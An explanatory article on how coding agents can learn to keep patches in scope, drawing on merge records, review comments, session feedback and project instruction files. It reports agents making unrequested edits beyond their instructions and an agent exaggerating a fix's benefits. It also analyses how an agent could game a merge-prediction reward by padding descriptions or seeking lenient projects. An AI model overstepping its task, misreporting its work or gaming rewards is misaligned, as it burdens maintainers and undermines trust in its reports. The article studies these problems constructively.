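| `count - 1` becomes `count` | Fail | Includes the last invoice | Required |
| New test | Pass | None | Supporting |
| `t` becomes `total` | Pass | None | Unrelated |
| First line spread over four | Pass | None | Unrelated |
| Input check | Pass | Counts below one now cause an error | Unrelated |

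The auditor must undo an edit completely. In the rename example, if `total = 0` goes back to `t = 0` but the other two lines keep the new name, the program crashes and the test fails, so the rename looks required.

Only one of the ten new lines in the function is required. Of the other nine, four come from layout changes, three from the rename and two from the input check. The input check is the edit that could break the billing page, but a line count would make the layout changes look worse. The auditor would record the rename as unrelated but acceptable under Google's guide.

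The labels also depend on the task. If the issue had asked for an error when the count is below one, the input check would be required. If the author had fixed the bug with `return sum(amounts[:count])`, the new line would be required, but the auditor would find a smaller fix in step 3. The auditor would then note that the two versions behave differently when `count` is too large, and let the maintainer choose.

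A second person should label the same edits without seeing the first set of labels or knowing whether an agent wrote the code. Both labelers should be allowed to answer "unsure." Auditing some human-written pull requests from the same project also helps, as a comparison. Judged by the tests alone, a third of the code blocks in the developers' own patches on SWE-bench Verified looked unneeded.

Software can suggest which code to cut from a patch, but it makes so many mistakes that a person should check its suggestions. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each part of a finished patch and drop whatever they couldn't justify. About two-thirds of the code the models dropped was unneeded, but they found only 36% of all the unneeded code. A second method automatically removed every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's tests and the project's existing tests. It found 67% of the unneeded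 code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task.

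## Using merge and rejection records as training labels

Public projects have recorded whether they merged each of many millions of proposed changes. If reviewers prefer small, single-purpose changes, those decisions should carry some information about scope, and the labels are free.

An agent could learn to imitate merged patches, which requires only accepted changes. Alternatively, researchers could train a judge, a model that predicts whether a project would accept a given change, on both accepted and rejected changes, then reward an agent for changes the judge rates highly. This could teach the agent to limit the scope of its changes only if projects reject changes for poor scope often enough for the judge to learn that pattern.

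### Imitating merged patches

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate merged pull requests. They collected 24 million from GitHub activity between January 2015 and August 2024, then cut these to about 11 million by removing bot submissions, empty changes, extremely large changes and other noise. They trained on pull requests that fixed a bug described in a linked issue.

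The model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, read the issue and the full text of several files, then wrote an edit. An answer in the wrong format got a reward of -1. Any other answer got a reward between 0 and 1, equal to the similarity between the model's patch and the merged one. Python's standard library calculates this as

similarity = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the two patches and M is the length of the text they share in the same order. The model attempted each task 16 times, and Wei and colleagues didn't run its code during training.

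Suppose a project merged the one-line fix to `total_due`. The table scores four possible patches against that fix by counting whole lines, to keep the arithmetic simple. The real reward compares the text in finer detail, so its values would differ.

| Patch | Changed lines | Lines shared with the merged patch | Similarity | Fixes the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | 2 | 2 | 4/4 = 1.00 | Yes |
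| `count - 1` becomes `count + 1` | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | No |
| `return sum(amounts[:count])` | 5 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 | Yes |
| Long version with all three extras | 15 | 2 | 4/17 = 0.24 | Yes |

The long version scores worst because its extra lines add to T but not to M. The reward therefore discourages unrelated edits without anyone having to define or label them. But it scores the `sum` version almost as low, and it ranks a broken patch above both working alternatives. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that comparing text may keep the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well.

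Wei and colleagues got worse results when they rewarded only exact matches with the merged patch than when they rewarded similarity to it. When only exact matches counted, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training because the model hardly ever reproduced a merged patch exactly. Given the right files to edit, that model solved 29.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, while the model trained on similarity solved 34.8%.

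To learn to limit its changes, an agent needs training examples that include files it should leave alone. Wei and colleagues at first included only the files that each pull request had changed, and their model learned to edit every file it was shown. They fixed this by having another model name related files that the developers hadn't changed, and adding those to the input.

Merged patches also contain unrelated edits. If the project had merged the long version of the fix, the one-line version would score only 0.24. The harm may be limited, because issues rarely mention such edits and the model can't guess most of them, so trying would usually lower its score. But it could learn to copy predictable habits, such as reordering imports whenever a file changes. These effects are inferred from the scoring formula. Wei and colleagues judged their model by the issues it solved, so how well it learned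 to avoid unrelated edits is unknown.

Their data end in August 2024, before coding agents opened many pull requests, and more recent merges may be worse examples. *Merged, Not Measured* rebuilt and ran 30 merged agent fixes for slow code. Eighteen delivered the improvement, nine brought no significant gain or made things slower, and 14 of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. In another case, the owner of an audio library merged an agent's 19-line fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was meant to save a result for reuse but never stored it, so the program kept recalculating it.

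### Why projects reject changes

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) covers 654 rejected pull requests from the popular projects in the AIDev dataset, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. Annotators read them and found no stated reason for rejection in 67.9%. Excessive size was the reason for 1.5% of the agents' rejections and none of the human ones.

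That 1.5% is eight pull requests out of 545, seven of them from Claude Code. In at least one case the contributor, rather than a reviewer, closed the pull request, apologizing for its size and promising to split it up. If a judge were trained on all 545 as examples of bad scope, only eight of the labels would be relevant, because the other 537 pull requests have a different recorded reason or no recorded reason.

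Collecting more records would help only slowly. At the same rate, 10,000 rejections for size would take

10,000 / (8/545) = about 681,000

rejected agent-written pull requests. AIDev's October 2025 release has 71,677 agent-written pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars, including the merged ones. The true requirement may be higher still. Nakashima and colleagues sampled the agents equally, but Claude Code had far fewer rejections than the others. Weighting each agent by its number of rejections lowers the rate to about 0.5% and raises the requirement to roughly 2.1 million. That estimate is shaky, since it depends heavily on the one Codex pull request among the eight.

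The contrast with people is weak too. If projects rejected human pull requests for size exactly as often as agents', the chance of finding none in a sample of 109 would be

(1 - 8/545)^109 = about 0.20

or one in five. The human sample is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.7%, which is above the agents' rate.

Ehsani and colleagues used different categories and also found few complaints about scope. Of the 562 rejected agent-written pull requests they read, 228 had closed without meaningful human involvement, 142 duplicated other work and 99 had failed automated checks, together 83% of the total. Complaints about size were counted under unwanted features, a category with only 24 pull requests.

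Bug fixes are the closest match to the `total_due` example. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) studied 306 rejected fixes by four agents and found no clear reason for 151. They sorted the rest into 14 categories, none of which is about size or scope. The most common were inactivity (53), failure of the agent itself (23) and failed checks (21). The reasons were also hard to identify from the discussions. Two of the researchers, labelling independently, disagreed on 93 of the 306 fixes, and the third settled those cases.

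*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only pull requests with at least one human comment, which should have made the reasons for rejection easier to find. Even so, 33.1% of 353 rejections had no visible reason. Another 31.2% were due to circumstances such as a duplicate or a newer version of the change, and 35.7% were clear failures by the agent. Even these failures are of little use for teaching scope, because they are changes that failed tests or checks, or that a reviewer said did not work. An agent can learn about most of them by running the tests.

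A more promising source might be pull requests that maintainers have publicly condemned. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" and "AI spam". Removing false matches left 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories.

The median pull request in this group changed 37 lines in two files, well within Google's size guideline. Of the 1,779 still available when the researchers looked for reasons, maintainers objected to the size of only 37, in some cases because the change was too small to be worth anyone's time. Another 49 had edits that didn't fit together or didn't match the description, the category closest to unrelated edits. Far more often, the maintainer cited the project's AI policy (141), couldn't make sense of the change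 (122) or said only that it looked AI-generated (117).

Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the pull requests. Raskin and colleagues describe this as most of them, but by their own count it is about a quarter. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, account for 339 of the 439 and 42% of the collection. Click doesn't allow generative AI, so even a perfectly scoped one-line fix by an agent could get the label there. A judge trained on these labels would probably learn which projects object to AI, but very little about which edits a task needs.

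The next table compares the six collections. *Merged, Not Measured* has a category for scope or noise, but it was not among the five most common reasons for rejection, the smallest of which accounted for 5%.

| Source | Pull requests read | No reason found | Size or scope given as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654 | 68% | 8, all by agents |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 41% (never reviewed) | No category, at most 24 |
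| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% | No category |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | No category |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | 480 | 61% | No more than about 5% |
| Raskin and colleagues | 1,779 | 25% | 37, including some that were too small |

The first five rows all draw on AIDev, so they aren't five independent confirmations. They also can't rule out that reviewers care about scope, since a maintainer can close an overly broad diff without giving a reason.

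### When maintainers review the same patch twice

Even a clear decision to accept or reject a patch may not be repeatable. In an experiment reported in March 2026, four active maintainers of three Python projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, and later models have long since surpassed even the newest two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

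The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would, without being told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could accept it or request changes. They had no automated checks to consult, and the organizers asked them not to hold missing tests against a patch. When they requested changes, they chose a main reason:

- The patch didn't fix the issue, or had bugs.
- It touched unrelated code and broke something.
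- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches for these issues. They accepted only 68% of them, although all 47 had already been merged.

The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a rate of 34% would give an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the agents' test-passing patches still fell short. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human author usually gets to respond to a review.

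The three rejection reasons don't separate poor scope from other problems. An unrelated edit would fall under the second reason if it broke something, and under the third, along with bad names and clumsy code, if it were harmless. The organizers also removed leftover debugging files before the review, so the maintainers never saw one kind of unneeded change. The experiment is good evidence that passing tests isn't enough for a merge, but it doesn't show how many of the rejections were about scope.

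Some of the 32% of human patches that failed the second review probably failed because the two reviews differed in real ways, rather than on a reviewer's whim. The code was old, standards may have risen since, and the original reviewers had test results. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%, so many of the disagreements were evidently over small remaining fixes. A judge could learn more from these scores than from yes-or-no labels.

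Taken at face value, though, the 68% limits how closely a trained judge can match the labels. Even a judge that recognized every mergeable patch would disagree with the label on about a third of them. Noise also makes small effects harder to detect. If maintainers accepted 95% of clean patches and 85% of those with a drive-by edit, it would take about 140 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 68% and 58%, the same ten-point difference would take about 360 of each.

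With enough data, a judge can average out random noise in the labels. More data doesn't help when the labels depend on something other than the change, because the judge learns that dependence more reliably.

### What a judge learns from merge labels

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained several models on AIDev's merge labels. The models used information available when each pull request was opened, such as the length of its title and description, the project's popularity, the time of day, and the numbers of changed lines and files, but not the code itself.

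The best judge had an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines the share of predicted merges that were real with the share of real merges that the judge predicted. Always answering "merged" scored 0.957, because 91.8% of the pull requests were merged. The published figures imply that the judge recognized only about one in twenty of the rejected ones.

A fairer test is to give the judge one merged and one rejected pull request and have it pick the merged one. It would be right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the data contained equal numbers of human and agent-written pull requests, it would be right 61% of the time. The lengths of the description and title helped it more than most measures of the diff. An agent rewarded by such a judge could therefore raise its score by changing the length of its descriptions without changing the code.

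A judge that read the code might do better, but its labels would be the same. *Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,105 agent fixes for slow code that projects had merged or rejected. Of the many possible explanations it compares for the outcome, the strongest was the share of earlier agent pull requests the project had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the new fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Each ten-point rise in that rate multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.3, with the agent, the size of the fix, its tests and other characteristics held fixed.

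Acceptance was also higher where the project had more experience with the particular agent. It was 37% where the project had never received a pull request from that agent, and 70% where it had merged 20 or more. The type of inefficiency, the presence of tests and the measurements in the pull request description did not reliably separate merged fixes from rejected ones.

These are correlations, and differences in patch quality may explain part of them. Projects that merge most agent-written pull requests may have operators who give better instructions and discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them. But the cause hardly matters for training a judge, because the judge can often identify the project from the code. If it learns that one project merges nearly everything, it will rate a bloated patch there above a tidy patch in a stricter project.

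The same problem would affect training an agent in live repositories, where it opens real pull requests and gets a reward for each merge. If it could choose where to submit, it could increase its reward fastest by finding lenient projects. Even with the projects fixed in advance, the reward would arrive days late or never, and maintainers who already have hundreds of pull requests waiting would be labelling training data unpaid.

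### Comparing changes within one project

When a merged and a rejected change come from the same project and agent, the outcome depends more on the change itself. *Merged, Not Measured* paired 40 merged fixes with 40 rejected ones, matching each pair by project and agent. The study showed both fixes to a Claude Opus model, without the outcomes, and asked which one it would merge. The model chose the merged fix in 33 of the 40 pairs, without having been trained on merge labels for this task.

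Its explanations were often about scope. They described the rejected fix as adding more machinery, such as new caches, options and helper modules, in 25 pairs, and the merged fix as doing so in nine. In one pair, from a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim, the project merged a Copilot fix that added seven lines and deleted six so that some code ran only when an overlay was visible. It rejected another that added 123 lines across ten files to store values for reuse. A reviewer had asked what the caching would save in practice, and Copilot had replied that the gains were much smaller than it first claimed.

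Simple counts were much less informative. The smaller fix was the merged one in only 23 of the 40 pairs, and the fix with the higher share of deletions among its changed lines was the merged one in 24. Across all the fixes, that share was higher for merged fixes (0.26) than for rejected ones (0.15), and the difference held within most projects that had both.

This measure would still make a poor reward. The one-line fix to `total_due` scores 0.5 because it deletes one line and adds one. The `sum` version scores 0.8 because it deletes four lines and adds one, although it changes far more of the existing code than the bug required.

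With only forty pairs, the model's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 93%. The model also considered readability and exaggerated descriptions, so it wasn't judging scope alone. Still, the result suggests that a careful reader can see much of what separates merged from rejected fixes, once the comparison removes differences between projects.

### Filtering the records

Merged patches are easier to clean than rejected ones. For imitation training, a developer could keep those that fix a single described issue, pass the project's tests and were approved by someone other than the author or the agent's operator. Auditing each edit would then remove many of the unrelated changes. Wei and colleagues found that the input should include nearby files that the author did not change. Patches to which reviewers added their own commits need separate treatment, because the reviewer wrote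 part of the final code. Peralta and colleagues found such commits in 28 of 364 merged agent-written pull requests.

Rejections need much stricter filtering. Only those in which a reviewer objected to the size of the change or to unrelated edits can teach an agent about scope. The training data must exclude changes closed because of inactivity, duplication, failed checks, an AI policy or an experiment, as well as those closed without explanation.

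Simple rules can't reliably separate explained from unexplained rejections. Nakashima and colleagues tried rules based on who closed the pull request, how quickly, and whether that person had left a comment. Their best-balanced rule flags pull requests that their own author closed within seven days, and it scored 69% on an F1 measure that gives explained and unexplained rejections equal weight. A person has to read the discussion, or check the labels of a language model that has read it.

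Researchers should then compare the surviving rejections only with merged changes from the same project and, where possible, the same agent and kind of task. To check that a judge hasn't just memorized which projects are lenient, they should test it on projects absent from its training data. A second maintainer should review a sample of the changes without seeing the first decision, so that researchers can compare the judge's errors with disagreements between maintainers.

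Only about 34 of the roughly 7,300 rejected agent-written pull requests in AIDev's popular projects were rejected for size, an estimate from weighting the sample from Nakashima and colleagues by each agent's number of rejections. That would leave too few to train a judge, but with similar cases from other sources there could be enough to test one. The judge could be an existing language model with no training on merge labels, like the one that read the 40 pairs.

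Pull requests that a reviewer sent back and later merged are probably more useful than outright rejections, because both versions come from the same author and project, and the reviewer often explains in comments what had to be removed.

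## Using review comments as training examples

A review comment points to a particular line, and the author often responds with a corrected version. An agent trained on these comments can learn which of the ten new lines in the long `total_due` fix a reviewer objected to, instead of having to infer it from thousands of decisions to merge or reject.

### Building an example from one comment

Suppose an issue says "The total leaves out the last invoice", and the author submits the `total_due` fix together with the rename. A reviewer comments on the line `total = 0`, "Please move this rename to its own pull request." The author uploads a second version, which differs from the first like this:

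```diff
-    total = 0
+    t = 0
     for i in range(count):
-        total += amounts[i]
-    return total
+        t += amounts[i]
+    return t
```

Someone collecting training data would then take these steps:

1. Save the issue and the code as it was before the author changed it.
2. Save the version the reviewer was looking at. The final version won't do, because the rename has gone.
3. Save the comment and its position in the diff.
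4. Find the next version in which those lines changed, and check that the author did what the comment asked and nothing else.
5. Run the tests on both versions. If only the second passes, the example is partly about a bug.

The same records can make three kinds of training item.

| Item | What the model receives | What it should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Issue, first version, comment | To write the second version |
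| Preference pair | Issue, original code | To prefer the second version to the first |
| Judge's item | Issue, original code, first version | To object to the rename but not to the corrected loop |

The revision item teaches an agent to carry out a reviewer's request, which is useful. But the comment identifies the rename as something to remove, so the model doesn't learn to leave it out without being told. The preference pair omits the comment because the agent won't have one when it writes its next fix.

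All three items need to include the issue, because the first version would have been right if the issue had also asked for a clearer variable name. That case would be worth adding to the judge's training data, with the same diff and "no objection" as the correct answer. Otherwise the judge may learn to object to every rename.

Preference pairs also work better when the reviewer overlooks an edit. Suppose both versions contained the input check and nobody mentioned it. An agent trained to imitate the second version would learn to add such checks. In a preference pair, the check's effect largely cancels out because it appears on both sides.

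### Datasets and systems built from comments

*Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) introduced CodeReviewer, the most widely used public collection of code reviews. Its revision examples contain the submitted code, a comment and the revised code, but not the issue the code was meant to address, so a model often can't learn from them whether an edit was part of the task.

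Many of the comments are also poor training material. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) read 383 of the collection's pairs of diffs and comments. They judged that 184 (48%) were not reliable examples for learning to write a useful comment from the diff alone. Of the comments in these pairs, 98 contained no request for a change, 61 depended on something outside the diff and 25 were unclear.

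Removing all 184 would probably remove many comments about scope. More than half of the 98 were questions, and "Is this rename related?" is a polite way to object. Whether an edit belongs in a change also usually depends on the task, which is outside the diff. Centellas-Claros and colleagues tried filtering the pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, but the best F1 score for usable pairs was only 0.65, against 0.55 for guessing. Both models are old, so current ones may do better.

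Another approach is to rewrite the comments. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) found that training on rewritten comments raised a comment-writing model's score from 7.71 to 11.26 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of shared word sequences. In a follow-up, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), rewritten comments also helped a small coding model reproduce the real revisions more closely. However, the rewriting model could turn a reviewer's vague doubt into a firm instruction.

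In 2023 Google described a system that suggests edits in response to reviewers' comments. Google's developers used the suggestions to address 7.5% of all comments, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The paper also cites another system that successfully implemented up to 31% of comments in an evaluation. That figure isn't comparable with Google's, which is a share of all comments in daily use.

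Reviewers now often make such requests directly to the agent that wrote the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 26% of people's review comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones in the same repositories. An agent that follows these instructions in one pull request can still make the same unrequested rename in the next.

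CoRAL trains a model to write the comments. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, began with CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, and 176,616 review rounds from the CodeReviewer collection. They first trained it to imitate reviewers' comments, then used reinforcement learning. In the most successful version, the model reads a diff and writes a comment, and a second model revises the code according to that comment. The reward depends on how closely the result matches the revision the real author made:

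reward = similarity to the real revision - λ × drift

Drift measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their values before reinforcement learning, and λ sets the weight of the drift penalty. Without this penalty, the model could learn to write nonsense that scores well.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tried two other rewards. One measured how close the model's comment was in meaning to the reviewer's. The other was based on the second model's loss, which is lower when that model assigns the real revision a higher probability.

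| Training | Median BLEU |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.05 |
| Reward based on the second model's loss | 7.31 |
| Reward for similarity to the reviewer's comment | 7.68 |
| Reward for similarity to the real revision | 8.67 |

All of these scores are low, but there are many ways to word the same request. OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a judge, rated CoRAL's comment better than the imitation-only model's in 70% of 1,000 comparisons and worse in 25%. Its choice matched a human's in 76% of a separate sample of 100 pairs.

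A reward based on revisions seems to produce more useful comments, but it is less suited to teaching agents to keep changes in scope. "Change `total` back to `t`" and "Move this rename to its own pull request" lead to the same revision, so they would earn about the same reward, although only the second explains the norm. CoRAL's comment writer is also given the diff without the issue, so it can't determine whether someone asked for the rename.

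### How often comments concern scope

*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests into 12 themes. None of the themes is about scope. The closest is "undo", which covers requests to revert or restore code and accounts for 10% of the comments.

That 10% is a poor estimate of how often reviewers object to a change's scope. A reviewer may want an edit undone because it is wrong. Some objections to scope could also be counted in other categories, such as style for unrelated formatting or refactoring for unnecessary code. Haider and Zimmermann still recommend that developers of coding agents reduce changes that don't contribute to a pull request's goal.

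*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a category for scope, but it covers reviewers who ask for too much. The study examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, to which developers had replied. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, and 1,763 of these (10.0%) were rejected because the suggestion went beyond the purpose of the pull request. In one case, a developer who was splitting up an earlier pull request at a colleague's request told CodeRabbit that its concern about styling was "beyond the scope of this PR."

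Replies like this one could make good training examples for a judge, because each comes with the stated purpose of the pull request, a suggested edit and a person's refusal.

Lin and colleagues trained models to predict whether developers would reject a comment, but they pooled all the reasons for rejection. The best model had an F1 score of 76%. If that score is for the rejected comments, a model that always predicted rejection would score about 72%.

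None of these studies counts reviewers' requests to remove unrelated edits or split a change, and none trains or tests a model on them. AlOmar and colleagues found such requests at OpenStack but didn't count them either. A useful first step would be for two people to label a few thousand human comments, reading each alongside its issue and full diff.

### Missing, mixed and personal objections

Some objections never reach the public record. In *The Verification Horizon*, a report on rewards for coding agents, the Qwen Team (2026) warns that the purpose of a pull request may depend on offline discussions or on what maintainers expect. Some task descriptions in the team's data referred to private Slack conversations. If a colleague asks in a chat to undo the rename, the project's history contains both versions of the code but not the reason for the change.

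*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests from agents and found that 288 (79.1%) had neither an exchange of feedback and revision nor commits from a reviewer. Almost all of the rest came from Copilot and Devin, so a dataset of revisions would mostly reflect those two agents.

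A lack of comments is also ambiguous, since the maintainer may have read and approved the code, tolerated an extra edit, or not looked. Yet CodeReviewer labels changes without comments as correct, which would include any unrelated rename that a reviewer let pass. A judge's examples of acceptable scope should come from changes that somebody has audited.

When a reviewer makes several requests, the author often addresses them all in one revision. CodeReviewer drops these cases, and also cases where one comment relates to several revisions. This keeps the data clean, but it probably removes many tangled pull requests, since those give reviewers the most to object to. Even a single comment can contain several requests. Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022), in *Concerns identified in code review*, had to split 22 comments while collecting 417 concerns from seven Java projects.

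A developer could rebuild the missing steps in these cases instead of dropping them. If the reviewer asked to remove both the rename and the input check, a script could remove only the rename from the first version, run the tests and save the result. Removing the check from that result would give a second pair, and each pair would differ by just one edit.

It is hard to tell whether a review comment reflects a project's norm or one reviewer's taste. A reviewer who dislikes renames may object to one that every other maintainer would accept. The author will often comply because that is the quickest way to get the change merged, so the revision shows only that the author complied. Before treating the comment as a norm, a developer should look for the same request from another maintainer or support in the contribution guide. If there is neither, the training example should at least record who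 the reviewer was.

### Comments written by AI reviewers

Much of the recent data comes from bots and agents. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-written pull requests and more than half of those on human-written pull requests. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) started with 9,403 comments and kept 2,735 after removing comments by bots, agents and people outside the study, along with bare acknowledgements and text in other languages.

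*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,791 comments by AI reviewers in 342 Python projects. Developers marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. These rates are hard to compare with the 36% acceptance that Lin and colleagues found for CodeRabbit, because that study included only comments with replies, about 9% of the total. Developers who agree with a comment may simply fix the code without replying.

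"Resolved" is also a weak label, because people can mark a discussion resolved without changing the code, or leave it open after accepting a suggestion. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 open discussions and found that developers had accepted the agent's suggestion in 114. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the agent was wrong. None of the study's 15 comment categories is about scope.

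AI comments sometimes prompt unnecessary work, which can do more harm than noise. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task to add an option to the table-writing code in the astronomy library Astropy. Working alone, an agent solved it with a 24-line patch. When a second agent reviewed the plan and asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, the first agent added a reading function and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the tests.

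This is only one case, but it shows how AI comments could reverse a label. If developers assumed that every revision improves on the version before it, they would label the 32-line patch as the better one. They should therefore exclude comments from known AI accounts and check the rest for text pasted from an AI. A person's reply to an AI comment is still worth keeping, particularly if the person refuses an unnecessary change.

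### Feedback from users' own sessions

People also correct agents during a coding session, before a pull request exists. These corrections avoid some of the problems with review comments because the session contains the original request, the agent's edit and the user's reaction.

The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at its own company used a coding assistant. A language model labelled each user reply as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. The model also gave a reason for each negative reply, and for 6.3% of them the reason was "overaction", meaning that the assistant had gone beyond its instructions. One user wrote, "Just execute the demo file, don't touch anything else."

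That comes to roughly 5,000 complaints, far more than the few dozen rejections for size among AIDev's popular projects. The true number may be higher, because the model could give only one reason and had to put errors, misunderstandings and omissions ahead of overaction. If a user complained about a bug and an unrequested rename together, the reply would count as an error. But overaction also includes things other than unrelated edits, such as starting to write code while the user was still discussing the approach.

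The sessions also supplied 9,253 ready-made preference pairs, in which the user rejected something, the assistant corrected it and the user accepted the correction. If overaction were as common in these pairs as among all complaints, about 580 of them would involve it.

The training method, Span-KTO, doesn't need pairs. It divides a session into passages, each containing the assistant's response to one user message, and gives each passage S a score:

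r(S) = sum over the tokens in S of (log p_new - log p_old)

Here p_old is the probability the model gave a token before this training, and p_new is the probability it gives now. Training raises the score of passages users approved of and lowers the score of those they complained about. The model imitates the neutral passages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate everything in the sessions. On an internal benchmark, the figure rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Leaving the rejected passages out of imitation training lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Those passages evidently contained a lot of useful work alongside whatever the user disliked.

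The Qwen Team also had an AI judge score the models' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified in six categories, including overaction. On tasks the models solved, Span-KTO improved all six scores by 0.5% to 6.8%, so any effect on overaction there was small. The team trained on every kind of complaint at once, so the result doesn't show the effect of training only on complaints about overaction.

Session feedback also has gaps. A user who writes "Revert to the previous version" asks the assistant to undo everything, without identifying the unwanted edit. A user who deletes an unrequested input check may leave no message for the model to label. A coding tool could detect such deletions by comparing the agent's edit with the code the user commits, although the user may have deleted the check for some other reason.

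The user in the session and the maintainer who later reviews the change may also want different things. A user who likes an unrequested rename will keep it, and training on that reaction would encourage the agent to offer more of them. Session feedback is therefore a better guide to what one user wants than to what a project will accept.

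## Giving an agent the project's norms as written instructions

Any project can write down what it wants and give the agent that text along with the task, whereas most projects can't train the model on review comments or users' sessions. The text may be one sentence in a prompt or a long instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding tools load at the start of a session.

### One sentence about keeping the original code

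Zhu and colleagues tested about the simplest instruction possible. They gave models the same damaged functions to repair under two prompts. One ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other was identical except that it added "but keep as much of the original code as possible."

Those ten words lowered the average excess edit distance, which measures how much more a repair changes than the smallest fix, from 0.195 to 0.131. The distance fell in all 50 model settings. The repairs also added 26.6% less complexity, and the share of functions repaired correctly rose by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings.

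Only the wording had changed, so the models must already have been able to make many of these smaller repairs, but they didn't do so by default. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model normally acts as if the user wanted robust code, and that the extra words lead it to treat the existing code as something to preserve.

But the sentence removed only about a third of the excess. GPT-5.5, one of the models that over-edited most, fell from 0.299 to 0.159, which is still more than twice what Claude Opus 4.7 scored without the sentence. Opus 4.7's score barely changed, since it had little excess to remove.

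The extra words may also have partly offset the word "complete" in the original request, although paraphrased prompts gave similar gains. The benchmark suits this instruction unusually well, because every planted bug has a fix of one or two lines. Telling a model to keep most of the code is therefore always good advice here, and it hints that the bug is small, which could be why more of the repairs were correct. Some real bugs need a larger change, and an agent with the same instruction might patch only the symptom because that takes fewer lines. We can't tell from this experiment how often that would happen.

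Longer instructions can name particular habits to avoid. *PreciseCoder* (2026), which trains models to debug, uses a prompt that forbids writing a new solution from the problem description, reformatting correct lines, and editing or adding comments. Writing a new solution was among the most common faults in Zhu and colleagues' most heavily over-edited repairs. But asking for small edits does not guarantee them, as the low precision scores on the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* showed.

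### Collecting a project's norms automatically

A sentence about keeping the original code could go into any project's prompt, but many norms differ between projects. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's norms before an agent starts work. It has five main steps:

1. Gather explicit rules. A program finds the project's contribution guides, other documentation, configuration files and automated workflows, and a language model extracts possible rules from them.
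2. Infer unwritten conventions. A model looks for behaviour that recurs in the code and proposes a general rule that would account for it.
3. Look for counterexamples. The system lists the code that the proposed rule would cover and inspects all or a sample of it. If some of that code contradicts the rule, the system can narrow the rule once and check again.
4. Verify each rule. The system compares the rule with the current code and, if a question remains, with the project's Git history. It then accepts the rule, rejects it or sets it aside for review.
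5. Write the accepted norms into text files organized by location, so that an agent editing a file can look up the norms for that file.

The counterexamples matter because a convention can look broader than it is. In Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates, two of the functions called filters, `first` and `random`, return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. A model might conclude that every filter that reduces a list to a single value should do this. But for an empty list, `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule to filters that select an item from the list. An agent given the broader rule might have changed `sum` to match it, an unrelated edit caused by the instructions themselves.

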